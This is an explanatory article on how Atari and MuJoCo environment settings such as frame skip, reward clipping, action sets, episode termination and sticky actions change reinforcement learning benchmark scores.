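# How environment versions and emulator details change reinforcement learning results

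## What a reinforcement learning score measures

Reinforcement learning is machine learning for sequences of decisions. A program acts, receives a number that rates the result, and acts again. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. Real machines are slow and break, so researchers do most of this work in software, and they compare their methods on shared collections of tasks. Much of the literature uses two families of tasks, Atari games and simulated robots. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) turned games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, into learning problems. Its software has the same name, usually shortened to ALE. The simulated robots run on a physics engine named MuJoCo. OpenAI gave both families a common programming interface, described in *OpenAI Gym* (Brockman, Cheung and colleagues, 2016). Gymnasium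 is the maintained successor to Gym.

Results on these tasks are reported as scores, such as points in the game Breakout or the robot task Ant. A score depends on both the learning program and the software that runs the task and measures performance. That software has changed many times since 2012, sometimes under an unchanged name, so scores reported for the same task may not be comparable.

### Agent, environment and decision process

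The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is the program it acts in. At each step the agent sends an action. The environment returns an observation, which is what the agent sees (such as a screen image or a list of joint angles), and a reward, which is a single number. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, now usually a neural network. An episode is one run from start to end, such as a game of Breakout played until no balls remain.

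Theorists describe the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP), which has five parts:

- *S*, the set of states the environment can be in;
- *A*, the set of actions open to the agent;
- *μ*, the start-state distribution, which gives the probability of beginning in each state;
- *T*, the transition function, where *T*(*s*, *a*) gives the probability of each next state after action *a* in state *s*;
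- *R*, the reward function, where *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) is the reward for getting from *s* to *s′* by action *a*.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. Write *M* for the five parts together and *π* for the policy. The score in a results table is then an estimate of

*J*(*π*, *M*) = the expected value of *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*_H,

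the rewards of one episode of *H* steps added up. Researchers estimate it by averaging over a number of episodes. A high *J* need not mean good play in a human sense. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, who reviewed how people used the ALE in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017), warned that in some games an agent can maximise its score by circling through small rewards and ignoring what a human would take to be the point of the game.

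The score *J* depends on both the policy and the environment *M*. Changing any part of *M* can change the score of a frozen policy. Retraining the agent in the altered *M* also changes the policy, because the agent learns from different transitions and rewards. A paper that retrains its agents reports both effects in one number.

In most tasks the agent never sees the state. A single Breakout screen shows where the ball is, but not which way it is going. The partially observable version of the formalism (POMDP) adds two parts to cover this, the set of possible observations Ω and the function *O* that gives the observation for each state. The Atari console has only 128 bytes of working memory, and Machado and colleagues note that this memory plus the joystick input is enough to infer what comes next. The agent normally gets a picture of 160 by 210 pixels instead. Castro, a researcher at Google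 DeepMind, argues in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) that the ALE is properly a POMDP, and that common preprocessing steps, such as giving the agent its last four observations at once, are ways of coping with the hidden part of the state.

Gymnasium implements all this with two commands, as Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain in *Gymnasium*. The command `reset` draws a start state from *μ* and returns an observation of it. The command `step` takes an action, draws the next state from *T*, and returns a new observation and a reward.

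Software has to stop an episode at some point, but the classical definition has no separate concept for this. In theory a process can run forever, and a task that finishes enters a state that it never leaves and where every reward is zero. Gymnasium separates two kinds of ending that the older Gym did not clearly distinguish. Termination ends an episode because of the state the environment has reached, such as when a game is over or a robot has fallen. Truncation ends it at a time limit. A learning algorithm should treat them differently, since the future value of a terminal state is zero, while after a truncation more reward would have come and the algorithm has to estimate it. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car race over a fixed number of laps. If crossing the finish line terminates the episode, the agent may cross it on a course that would lead to a crash a moment later, because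 the episode ends before the crash. If crossing the line only truncates the episode, the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued, which is slower and safer.

### One action on its way to the game and back

Suppose an agent is playing Breakout, and its network puts out the number 3.

The number first reaches a wrapper, which is code placed around the environment to change what goes in or comes out. The wrapper calls `step(3)` on the Gymnasium interface, which passes the number to the ALE. The ALE turns it into a joystick movement, and a setting determines which one. The Atari joystick has nine positions and a button, which makes 18 possible actions. In the full list, as numbered on the *Environments* page of the Farama Foundation, the non-profit that maintains Gymnasium and the ALE, 3 is "right". By default, however, the ALE offers only the actions that have an effect in the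 game. For Breakout these are "do nothing", "fire", "right" and "left", counted from zero, so 3 is "left". A network trained under one setting and tested under the other would steer the wrong way.

The ALE passes the movement to Stella, an open-source emulator (a program that imitates the console's hardware). Stella runs the two-to-four-kilobyte game program, originally stored on a cartridge, for one frame (one screen update). The paddle and ball move, and a brick may disappear.

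The ALE then takes the new screen from Stella, works out the score and checks whether the game has ended. The reward is normally the change in score. The cartridge does not define a reward, so for every supported game somebody had to write one function for the reward and another for the end of the episode. These functions can contain errors. The Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026) list corrections to the end-of-game signal in Q*bert in 2017 and in Chopper Command in 2022.

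The agent usually does not choose a new action every frame. With a frame skip of 4, the software applies the same action for four frames. In Hugging Face's *atari environment*, a loop sends the action to the ALE once per frame, adds up the rewards, and stops early if the game ends. A typical wrapper then shrinks the picture to 84 by 84 grey pixels, stacks it with the previous three, and clips the reward to between −1 and 1. Clipping lets one set of learning parameters work for games with very different point scales, but as Castro observes, it also makes a reward of 1,000 look the same as a reward of 1. Researchers publish scores in unclipped game points, so the reward function *R* used in training differs from the one used in evaluation.

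Nearly every layer has settings, and each acts on an identifiable part of the decision process:

| Layer | Setting | Part it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper | Resizing, grey conversion, stacking of frames | Ω and *O* |
| Wrapper | Clipping of rewards | *R*, in training |
| Wrapper | Random number of "do nothing" actions at the start | *μ* |
| Wrapper | Ending the episode at a lost life | End of episode |
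| Gymnasium interface | Default time limit | End of episode |
| ALE | Full or reduced action list | *A* |
| ALE | Frame skip; chance that the previous action repeats | *T*, and the reward per step |
| ALE | Screen image or memory contents as observation | Ω and *O* |
| Stella and cartridge | Game mode and difficulty switch | *T*, sometimes *A* |
| Stella and cartridge | Regional edition of the game | *O* |

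The last row concerns the edition of the game. Publishers sold Breakout in editions for different television standards, which play alike but can look very different on screen, according to the release post *The Arcade Learning Environment: Version 0.7*. Since that version, the ALE's tools for managing game files have accepted only copies whose file fingerprints are on a published list.

Some of these settings affect scores a great deal, as the oldest ALE results illustrate. Bellemare and colleagues ran one learning algorithm with several kinds of input. In Boxing it averaged 44 points when it read the console's memory and at most 16 when it worked from the screen. In Zaxxon it averaged 304 points from memory and 3,365 from the best of the screen encodings. Scores also varied widely among the screen encodings, so the difference between memory and pixels doesn't explain the whole gap. The ALE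 can also save the emulator's state and restore it later, which lets a planning program try out moves before committing to one. A standard search method with this access scored 290,700 in Asterix, while the best learning agent, which lacked it, scored 987. The game, actions and points were the same for both.

### The same name for different problems

Results from before and after a change to an environment are not comparable, so Brockman and colleagues guaranteed that any change to a Gym environment would come with a higher version number. A changed CartPole-v0, for example, would become CartPole-v1. Gymnasium keeps this rule as a convention.

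It has not always held. In February 2022 the maintainers of the ALE released version 0.7.4, which changed the defaults of the Atari environments whose names end in -v5 but kept the names. Frame skip went from 5 to 4, and the action list from full to reduced. Castro gives the reduced list for the game Phoenix as 8 actions, so ALE/Phoenix-v5 at first had 18 actions and 12 decisions a second, and a few months later had 8 actions and 15 decisions a second, which changed both *A* and *T*. If a paper from that spring gives only the name "ALE/Phoenix-v5", readers can't tell from the name alone which of the two problems it used.

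A game's name alone does not specify the environment in which an agent was scored. Pong in the ALE's -v5 series repeats the agent's previous action with a probability of 25%. Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation* describes an Atari environment, also built on the ALE, in which Pong is the default game and the probability of a repeat is zero unless the user sets it. Both settings are valid, but they define different decision processes, so a score from one does not measure performance in the other.

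### A simulated robot

The MuJoCo tasks have the same structure, with a physics engine in place of the emulator. In Ant, a four-legged robot has to run forward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Ant* page for version 5, the agent sends eight numbers between −1 and 1, one torque for each joint. MuJoCo applies them for five physics updates of 0.01 seconds each, so each step lasts 0.05 simulated seconds. The agent gets back 105 numbers, of which 27 are positions and velocities and 78 describe external forces on the body parts. The starting position and velocities include a little random noise, which is *μ*. The episode terminates if the height of the torso leaves the range from 0.2 to 1 metre, and by default it is truncated after 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds.

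No game designer supplied the points here. The authors of the environment wrote the whole reward function themselves, and every weight in it is an adjustable setting. Per step, the ant receives

The agent's reward is 1 for being upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus 0.5 times the sum of the squared torques, minus a small penalty for contact forces.

An ant that stood still for a full episode without effort would score about 1,000. One that moved at a steady metre per second would score about 2,000 before the penalties. Halving the bonus for being upright would lower both scores by 500 points, even if the ants moved exactly as before. Raising the frame skip from five physics updates per step to ten would make the limit of 1,000 steps cover 100 seconds, so the ant would have to stay up twice as long for the same bonus and could correct its balance only half as often.

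### Frames, steps and days of play

An Atari game shows 60 frames a second. With a frame skip of 4, an agent makes 60 / 4 = 15 decisions, or steps, a second, and with a skip of 5, the setting in the original ALE experiments, it makes 12. Papers measure training time in either frames or steps, which causes confusion. A full Atari experiment usually lasts 200 million frames. At a skip of 4 that is 50 million steps, and at 60 frames a second it is 3.3 million seconds, or about 38 days of continuous play. (Castro's paper gives 38 hours, which is a mistake.) The popular short benchmark Atari 100k counts steps, and its 100,000 steps are 400,000 frames, or a little under two hours of play. Comparing 200 million directly with 100,000 makes the full experiment seem 2,000 times as long as the short one, when it is actually 500 times as long.

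Machado and colleagues recommend measuring training in frames, including skipped ones. They also advise against training every agent for a fixed number of episodes, as the first ALE benchmarks did. In many games a better player survives longer, so an agent that improved early also received more training data than other agents.

Frame skip also affects how heavily the learning algorithm discounts future rewards. Most algorithms maximise a discounted sum, in which a reward *t* steps ahead counts for only *γ*^*t* of its value, with *γ* a little below 1. At the common value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37%. A hundred steps are 6.7 seconds of play at a skip of 4 and 8.3 seconds at a skip of 5, so an unchanged agent discounts rewards more slowly per second of play at the higher skip.

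### The human-normalised score

Points in Breakout and points in Seaquest have no common scale, so researchers who want one figure for many games convert them first. The usual conversion goes back to the deep Q-network (DQN), the DeepMind agent that learned 49 Atari games from the screen. Kumaran and Hassabis (2015), in *From Pixels to Actions*, give it as

human-normalised score = 100% × (agent − random) / (human − random),

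where "random" is the score of random play and "human" that of a professional games tester. Suppose random play earns 200 points in some game, the tester 5,200 and the agent 3,200. The agent then stands at 3,000 / 5,000 = 60%. Now suppose a new release makes the game easier and the same agent earns 4,200. Its normalised score becomes 80%, provided that nobody measures the tester and the random player again, and usually nobody does. The numerator then mixes an agent's score from one decision process with a random score from another, and the denominator comes wholly from the old one.

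The choice of human player affects the normalised score just as much. Bellemare and colleagues published scores for a beginner who had never played Atari games, but cautioned that these were not meant as accurate human-level benchmarks. In Seaquest, the beginner averaged 156 points, random play 108, and their best learning agent 665. The formula therefore gives the agent 1,160% of human level, although it used a simple method that predates DQN. In Boxing, the beginner did worse than random play (−2 against −1), so the denominator is negative and an agent's normalised score falls as its raw score rises. The random baseline also depends on settings. In those experiments, the random player chose a new action on every frame, while the learning agents had to hold each action for five frames.

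## Frame skip, lost lives and action sets: settings from the first Atari agents

Most Atari agents since 2015 have used settings that two groups of researchers chose for their own experiments. Bellemare and colleagues chose the earliest settings for the first ALE benchmarks, in 2012 and 2013. Mnih and colleagues at DeepMind changed several of them for DQN, which first appeared in 2013 and is best known in its 2015 version. Later researchers often adopted DQN's settings along with its learning method.

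| Setting | First ALE benchmarks | DQN (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Frame skip | 5 | 4 |
| Treatment of flicker | Average of two frames | Pixel-by-pixel maximum of two frames |
| Reward scale | Points divided by the first non-zero reward | Points clipped to between −1 and 1 |
| End of a training episode | Game over | Lost life |

DQN also stacked its last four images, and it chose only among the actions that have an effect in the game at hand.

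Frame skipping saves computation because emulating a frame takes much less of it than running a neural network. At a skip of 4, the network runs a quarter as often. *An Analysis of Frame-skipping in Reinforcement Learning* (Kalyanakrishnan, Bhatt and colleagues, 2021) gives this saving as the reason for DQN's setting. Machado and colleagues add that skipping makes the learning problem simpler. They list 4 and 5 as common values but don't argue for one over the other.

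Flicker in Atari games stems from the console's hardware. Programmers often drew an object only on every other frame, because the phosphor of a 1970s television glowed long enough to hide the gap. An agent that looks at single frames can miss such an object. Braylan, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2015) note in *Frame Skip Is a Powerful Parameter for Learning to Play Atari* that the lasers in Space Invaders vanish on every fourth frame, so an agent that looks only at every fourth frame can miss them. Merging two neighbouring frames solves the problem. The ALE still offers the older averaging method, but it is off by default, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*.

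### Which frames reach the network

The combination of frame skipping, merging and stacking confused people who tried to reimplement DQN. The blogger danieltakeshi (2016), in *frame skipping and preprocessing for deep q networks on atari 2600 games*, found DeepMind's descriptions ambiguous and worked out the details from Nathan Sprague's open-source reimplementation.

Number the raw frames from 1, and suppose the agent has made four decisions, each held for four frames. After frame 16 the network receives

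input = [max(3, 4), max(7, 8), max(11, 12), max(15, 16)].

Here max(3, 4) is an image in which each pixel has the higher of its two values in frames 3 and 4. Frames 1, 2, 5, 6, 9, 10, 13 and 14 never reach the network, so it misses half of what the console draws. The agent now picks an action, the ALE applies it during frames 17 to 20, and the next input is

input = [max(7, 8), max(11, 12), max(15, 16), max(19, 20)].

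Successive inputs overlap, and each merged image takes part in four decisions. (Castro gives a general formula for the stack, but its three older pairs come out one frame too early.)

The input, a stack of four images, covers 14 frames, or 0.23 seconds. Four frames in a row would cover only 0.07 seconds, which danieltakeshi argues is too short to show enough motion, especially after the wrapper shrinks the picture. Frame skip therefore changes what the agent observes as well as how often it acts. At a skip of 5, the same stack would cover 17 frames. Frame skip also changes the effect of reward clipping. A typical wrapper clips the total reward for each step, so two bricks broken in one step count as one.

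### Reaction time and planning

Suppose an enemy appears on frame 17, just after the agent has chosen an action. The agent first sees it after frame 20 and responds from frame 21, four frames late. The longest delay equals the frame skip. The table lists this delay in milliseconds, along with the weight an agent gives a reward ten seconds away if it discounts by the usual 0.99 per decision.

| Frame skip | Decisions per second | Longest delay | Weight of a reward 10 seconds ahead |
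|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 17 ms | 0.2% |
| 4 | 15 | 67 ms | 22% |
| 5 | 12 | 83 ms | 30% |
| 30 | 2 | 500 ms | 82% |

An agent that acts on every frame can win by reacting faster than any human can. Braylan and colleagues mention such strategies in Bowling, Kung Fu Master, Video Pinball and Beam Rider, and they see ruling them out as an advantage of long frame skips.

The last column follows from DQN's use of a fixed discount factor *γ* per decision. Keeping the same discount per second when moving from a skip of 4 to a skip of 5 requires lowering *γ* from 0.99 to about 0.9875. If *γ* stays at 0.99, a comparison of the two skips changes the agent's objective as well as the skip.

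Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues instead keep *γ* fixed per frame, which separates the effects. If the agent holds each action for *d* frames, its effective planning horizon is then 1/(1 − *γ*^*d*) decisions. With *γ* = 0.99, that is 100 decisions without skipping (*d* = 1) and about 25 at *d* = 4. Both horizons cover roughly 100 frames of play, but the agent with the longer skip makes about a quarter as many decisions in that time.

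The shorter chain matters because learned values contain errors. If an agent's estimates of the value of each action are off by at most *ε*, then acting on them costs it at most

2*ε* × *γ*^*d* / (1 − *γ*^*d*)

compared with the best policy available at that skip. With *γ* = 0.99 this limit is 198*ε* at a skip of 1 and 49*ε* at a skip of 4.

Against this stands the cost of holding an action too long. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues define the "price of inertia" Δ as the most an agent can lose, in any state, by doing the same thing twice before it returns to optimal play. They prove that repetition lowers the best achievable value by at most

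Δ × (1 − *γ*^(*d*−1)) / ((1 − *γ*)(1 − *γ*^*d*)),

which is zero at a skip of 1 and 75Δ at a skip of 4, again with *γ* = 0.99. Both formulas are worst-case limits, so they do not predict a score. They do suggest where a long skip should help: in games that forgive a late correction, and with agents whose value estimates are poor.

The same researchers tested whether a long skip helps only because it has the effect of heavier discounting. They used Acrobot, a Gym task in which a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a given height in as few steps as possible. Lowering *γ* from 1 to 0.99 without skipping shortened the learned solution by 11.8 steps, to 95.6. Keeping *γ* at 1 and holding each action for five steps shortened it further, and a skip of 3 with *γ* at 0.999 gave the best result. In a simulated soccer task, a defender that decided at every step played barely better than random,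 while one that held each choice for 32 steps outperformed a defender from a team that had won the RoboCup competition twice.

### How much frame skip moves Atari scores

Braylan and colleagues treated frame skip as something to tune. They trained neural networks by an evolutionary method named ESP, which evolves a separate population of neurons for each hidden node instead of evolving whole networks. The networks received a representation of the objects on the screen in place of raw pixels. For each of six games they compared four settings: 0, 20, 60 and 180 skipped frames, with five runs of 200 generations each. These numbers count only the frames in between decisions, so 0 means a decision on every frame. (By the same way of counting, their paper lists the skip of the first ALE benchmarks as 4, where most others write 5.)

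| Game | Best number of skipped frames | ESP score at that setting | HNEAT, deciding on every frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 60 | 1,663 | 1,737 |
| Breakout | 0 | 34 | 44 |
| Pong | 0 | 15.4 | 15.2 |
| Q*bert | 20 | 3,380 | 2,165 |
| Seaquest | 180 | 2,258 | 2,508 |
| Space Invaders | 60 | 1,912 | 1,481 |

HNEAT is an earlier evolutionary method. ESP did best when it chose an action on every frame in Breakout and Pong, where the paddle has to be in the right place at the right moment. With 180 skipped frames, its Breakout score was always 0. In the other four games it did better with long skips, and in Q*bert and Space Invaders it beat every published result that Braylan and colleagues compared it with, including the 2013 DQN's scores of 1,952 and 581.

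The best skip seems to depend on the learning method as well as the game. In Seaquest, ESP reached its best score when it made one decision every three seconds, but HNEAT scored more while deciding 60 times a second. Two features of the experiment also favour long skips. First, the score of a run was the highest that any agent had reached in any episode so far, which rewards lucky play. Second, with a skip of 180 frames, one minute of Seaquest takes only 20 decisions, few enough that evolution may have found a good fixed sequence for a game that always began the same way.

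*Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) applied DQN's learning method to the console's 128 bytes of memory and found a similar split between games. In Seaquest, a small network's best scores were 2,064 at a skip of 8 and 2,093 at a skip of 30, and a larger network's were 2,284 and 2,044. In Breakout, a skip of 8 did slightly worse than a skip of 4, and the experimenters did not run a skip of 30 because they expected it to be disastrous.

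Repeating each action for longer also helps an agent explore, because random actions that change 60 times a second mostly cancel out. The exploration phase of *Go-Explore* (2019), a method for games with very rare rewards, repeated the previous action with 95% probability at each decision, so an action lasted 20 decisions on average. With a frame skip of 4, that is 80 game frames, or 1.3 seconds. A reader who mistook each decision for one game frame would get a third of a second, so the paper always specifies "game frame" or "training frame".

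The most recent measurements come from Castro, who in October 2025 trained DQN on Atari-5, five games that other researchers had selected statistically to represent the full collection. Castro used the DQN implementation in Dopamine, Google's library of reinforcement learning agents. One set of runs varied frame skip and frame stacking, with five random seeds for each setting. Castro describes both settings as having a "big impact" on performance, but presents the results as learning curves with 95% confidence intervals and does not quantify the differences.

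Castro counts this as evidence that the ALE is only partially observable. The inference is sound for stacking, because older screens would add nothing if a single screen held everything relevant. It is weaker for skipping, because repeating an action across skipped frames can lower the score even when the agent sees the full state. Kalyanakrishnan and colleagues showed this in a small grid world with pits, where the best possible score fell steadily as the skip grew.

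Frame skip can be seen as part of the environment, because the ALE applies it, or as part of the agent, because researchers tune it. *Dynamic Frame skip Deep Q Network* (2016) let the agent learn how long to hold each action. Machado and colleagues regard the time scale on which an agent operates as an algorithmic choice. On that view, two agents with different skips are comparable if both papers state the skip and count training in game frames. On the stricter view that frame skip belongs to the environment, the two agents are playing different games. On either view, an unintended skip makes the comparison misleading. This can happen when a wrapper and the ALE each apply a skip of 4, which gives the agent a skip of 16.

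### Clipped rewards and the wrong game of bowling

Unlike frame skip, reward clipping can change the goal of the game. Atari points are whole numbers, so clipping rewards to between −1 and 1 keeps only their sign, and an agent trained this way maximises the number of times it scores rather than its total points.

In most games, maximising clipped rewards is close enough to maximising points, but not in Bowling. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, describe agents that learned to avoid strikes and spares. A human aims for ten strikes in a row and a single reward of 300 points, but clipping reduces that reward to 1, so the agent collects more by knocking the pins over one at a time. They suspect a related problem in Kangaroo, where agents gathered easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next. Finishing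 a level may earn more points, but after clipping it counts no more than any other reward. Published scores use unclipped points, so low scores in these games are partly an effect of the reward-clipping wrapper.

Dividing rewards by the first non-zero reward, as in the first ALE benchmarks, preserves their ratios but relies on that first reward being typical of the game. Toromanoff and colleagues suggest other ways to keep the size of rewards, such as learning a reversible transformation of the values.

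### Four actions or eighteen

Not every game uses all 18 actions. *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* lists 4 for Breakout, 6 for Bowling and 18 for Seaquest. DQN and many of its successors used the reduced list for each game, so the agent didn't have to learn which actions were duplicates. Machado and colleagues recommend the full list for every game. Toromanoff and colleagues follow this recommendation, arguing that the reduced list gives the agent knowledge about the particular game and makes results harder to reproduce.

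Breakout shows how the choice of action set affects an agent. Farebrother and Castro point out in *CALE* (2024) that people originally played it with a paddle controller, a wheel that the player turns. The ALE translates joystick actions into turns of the wheel, and every action with "right" in its name turns it to the right, including "up-right" and "down-right-fire". In the Farama Foundation's list of 18 actions, 6 move the paddle right, 6 move it left and 6 leave it still. In the reduced list of four, one moves it right, one moves it left and two leave it still.

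An agent that picks actions at random, as most do early in training, therefore moves the paddle on two thirds of its decisions with the full list and half with the reduced one. It presses the fire button on half of its decisions with the full list and a quarter with the reduced one. These differences can change the score for random play, which is used to calculate every human-normalised score.

Castro's runs on the Atari-5 games included this setting too, and the paper describes its possible effect on reported performance as large, again without giving a figure. The Farama Foundation warns in its documentation of a "potentially high impact" and asks researchers to state which list they used.

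Stating which action set an agent used may not be enough. Toromanoff and colleagues report that, for some games, the minimal action set differed between versions of the standard Atari library. They say this difference caused a problem Fabio Graetz had in 2018 when he tried to match DeepMind's score in Breakout. Two researchers could both write "minimal action set", use the same game and algorithm, and still give their agents different actions to choose from. Perhaps the best argument for using the full action set is that it avoids this ambiguity.

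### Ending an episode at a lost life

Losing a ball in Breakout doesn't reduce the score, but it makes the game end sooner, so the player misses points it could have scored later. If that end is a minute away, an agent with a frame skip of 4 has 900 decisions to go. At a discount of 0.99 per decision, a reward that far away counts for about 0.01% of its value, so the agent has very little incentive to avoid losing the ball.

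DQN's developers dealt with this by ending each training episode at the first lost life. Since a learning algorithm assigns zero future value to a terminal state, the loss of a life then wipes out all expected points at once, and the agent gets a strong and immediate signal to avoid it. In evaluation they let the game run to its end. The signal has another advantage in games that wait for the player to press a button after each death. Toromanoff and colleagues found that agents can get stuck there for long stretches and fill their memory of past play with useless experience, and they think that training through to game over makes this worse. (They also suspect that the full action list makes the button harder to find. For Breakout the count above points the other way, at least while the agent acts at random.)

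The objection to ending an episode at a lost life is that a player with four lives left can keep playing, and an agent trained as if the game were over cannot learn when a risk is worth a life. Machado and colleagues cite a 2016 finding by Bellemare and others that this practice can lower an agent's performance. They also object on principle, because the number of lives is information about a particular kind of game, and the ALE is supposed to test learning without such help. They recommend ending episodes only when the game is over. Toromanoff and colleagues add that an agent that receives the life-loss signal has an advantage over one that does not, so a table that mixes the two does not compare their algorithms fairly.

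The argument from principle seems stronger than the one from performance. The signal probably helps in some games and hurts in others, so its effect on performance doesn't support a general rule. But a benchmark for general agents becomes less meaningful if each agent gets a different amount of guidance.

Popular libraries still have different defaults for whether losing a life ends an episode, a situation Castro calls frustrating. In Castro's DQN runs, changing this setting could change performance by a large amount. Gymnasium and Dopamine end an episode only at game over, while Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, two widely used collections of learning algorithms, end it when a life is lost. Those two share a default because CleanRL takes its Atari wrappers from Stable-Baselines3.

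The same wrappers press the fire button after each reset in games that wait for it, and Castro lists no such option for Gymnasium or Dopamine. Someone who runs CleanRL's defaults and compares the result with published Dopamine scores has therefore changed two rules, even if the algorithm is the same. If the program also logs the points of each training episode, those points cover only one life.

Toromanoff and colleagues give a rough idea of how much such rules can affect scores in combination. They retrained Rainbow, an agent that combines six improvements to DQN, with the full action list and without the life signal. They scored it on a scale where 100% is the human world record for each game. Rainbow's median over the games fell from 4.20% as originally published to 2.61% in the new runs, and its mean fell from 24.1% to 17.1%. The median fell by 1.59 percentage points, almost as much as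 the 1.8-point gap between DQN and Rainbow when both trained under the same rules.

The changes to lives and action sets explain only part of the drop. The original score came from the best version of the agent found during training, while the new score is an average over training episodes, and most games had only one new run. In the new runs, the ALE also repeated the agent's previous action at random a quarter of the time.

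## Deterministic games, memorised play and sticky actions

The random repeats in those runs follow a rule called sticky actions, which Machado and colleagues added to the ALE in 2017. Without such a rule, an Atari game in the emulator unfolds identically whenever the player makes the same moves. A program can then earn points by replaying a memorised list of actions (open-loop play) instead of basing each action on what it observes on the screen (closed-loop play).

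### Why identical actions give identical games

The Atari 2600 had no source of random numbers. On each frame the game program works out the next state of the machine from the present contents of its memory, registers and timers and from the joystick. If *s*_t is the state at frame *t* and *a*_t the joystick input, then

*s*_(t+1) = *f*(*s*_t, *a*_t)

for a fixed function *f*. Apply this repeatedly and the state after any number of frames depends only on the starting state and the list of inputs. The same holds in Stella.

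Programmers of the time still wanted games that varied, and *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) describes how they did this. They commonly used a linear feedback shift register, a short routine that turns one number into the next in a long, random-looking sequence. The first number was fixed on the cartridge, but the routine ran once per frame from the title screen onwards, so the number in use when play began depended on how long the person took to start. Other games used the player's moves as a source of randomness. Both methods rely on a human's imprecise timing, so a program that starts on the same frame and sends the same inputs gets the same "random" numbers every time.

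*Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021) reports that the Stella emulator fills the console's memory with random values at start-up, using a seed taken from the system clock. The ALE's developers wrote code to cancel this variation and guarantee a single starting configuration. They deliberately made the games fully repeatable, which makes experiments easier to reproduce but also makes memorising possible.

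### The Brute

Some of Machado's co-authors built a program, the Brute, to exploit this repeatability. It stores everything that has happened to it in a tree. The root is the start of the game, each branch is an action together with the observation that followed, and each node stands for one complete history *h* = *a*₁, *o*₁, *a*₂, *o*₂ and so on. It works as follows:

1. Play an episode and add its history to the tree.
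2. Walk back from the last node to the root. At each node, set the value of the action taken to *q*(*h*, *a*) = *r* + max *q*(*h′*, *b*), where *r* is the reward, *h′* is the history after the action, and the maximum runs over all next actions *b*. An action nobody has tried counts as minus infinity.
3. Start the next episode at the root and take the action with the highest value at each node, apart from an occasional random one.
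4. After a random action has led off the recorded path, all values are minus infinity, so choose at random until the episode ends. If the new ending is better, step 2 makes it part of the best path.

The Brute needs only one sample per branch, because the same action after the same history always has the same result. The value *q* is the score of the best continuation found so far. In a game with randomness, the Brute would have to try every branch many times, and its chance of returning to a particular history would shrink exponentially with the length of that history.

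The Brute takes fewer random actions at nodes it has visited often, so it mostly replays its best path and varies the later parts. Machado and colleagues describe the rate after *n* visits as 0.05 / log(*n* + 1), but list it as 0.005 / log(*n* + 2) in their experimental settings. Along a path of nodes with 1,000 visits each, at 12 decisions a second, the first formula produces a random action about every 12 seconds and the second about every two minutes.

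The Brute works because, in most Atari games, a single action matters little and pursuing one promising line of play is effective. But it treats two routes to the same screen as separate branches, so nothing it finds on one carries over to the other. If an enemy were one pixel out of place, the Brute would have no recorded action to take.

Although the Brute could not have coped with even the slightest change in a game, Bellemare and colleagues reported in 2015 that it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games. They used a different evaluation protocol from the later tests described below, in which the Brute did less well.

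### Neural networks that memorise

The Brute memorises by design, but Hausknecht and Stone studied a neural network that had learned to memorise through training. They compared two agents from earlier work on HyperNEAT, a method that evolves neural networks. Memorizing-NEAT had evolved on fully deterministic games, while randomized-NEAT had evolved on the same games but took a random action 0.5% of the time. Randomized-NEAT scored lower in deterministic play but tolerated randomness better.

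They then ran both agents, without further training, on all 61 games that the ALE supported, adding randomness in one of three ways. They argued that a good method of adding randomness should reduce the memorising agent's performance without affecting the other agent's.

- Between 0 and 499 "do nothing" actions at the start changed the memorising agent's score in every game except Pitfall, where it scored zero either way. But this also hurt randomized-NEAT badly.
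- Random actions during play ruined the memorising agent even at a rate of 0.5%.
- Random repeats of the last action hurt the memorising agent just as much and had very little effect on randomized-NEAT.

The last result is stronger than it looks, because randomized-NEAT had evolved with random actions, not repeated ones. Hausknecht and Stone present these results as box plots of standardised scores over all games, from a single evaluation per setting, so the plots show the overall pattern but not the loss in any one game.

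### Sticky actions

Machado and colleagues turned random repeats into a standard rule. At each frame the agent's current choice is *a*, and the emulator executes

- *a*, with probability 1 − *ς*;
- the action it executed on the previous frame, with probability *ς*.

The stickiness *ς* is the probability that the environment repeats the last executed action instead of taking the agent's new one. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* recommends a value of 0.25. Sticky actions require no change to the Stella emulator because they only alter its inputs. In the decision process, they make the transition function *T* random and add the last executed action to the state.

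Suppose the emulator has been executing "left" and the agent switches to "right" and stays with it. For "left" to continue for exactly *k* more frames, the emulator has to repeat *k* times, with probability *ς*^*k*, and then obey once, with probability 1 − *ς*. Hence

P(exactly *k* repeats) = *ς*^*k* × (1 − *ς*) = 0.25^*k* × 0.75.

The 2017 paper swaps *ς* and 1 − *ς*, printing the formula as (1 − *ς*)^*k* × *ς*. The table shows the effect of this error at a stickiness of 0.25.

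| Delay in frames | Correct formula | Formula as printed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 18.8% | 18.8% |
| 2 | 4.7% | 14.1% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 10.5% |
| 4 or more | 0.4% | 31.6% |
| Average delay | 0.33 frames (6 ms) | 3 frames (50 ms) |

Sticky actions are a mild disturbance. Once the emulator has executed the new action, a further repeat changes nothing, because the previous and current actions are now the same. With a frame skip of 4, an agent loses a decision completely only if the emulator repeats the old action four times in a row, which happens in 1 of every 256 changes of action. This holds only if the rule applies at every frame, as Machado and colleagues specify. If a programmer applied it once per decision, the agent would completely lose a quarter of its changes of action.

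When an agent replays a memorised list of actions, each change of action has a 0.75 chance of happening on time. If the list contains 20 changes, all of them happen on time in 0.75^20 of attempts, or about one in 315. With 100 changes, the chance is about one in three trillion. A late action doesn't always matter, but when it does, a closed-loop agent sees the altered screen and can correct for it.

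### Five games with and without sticky actions

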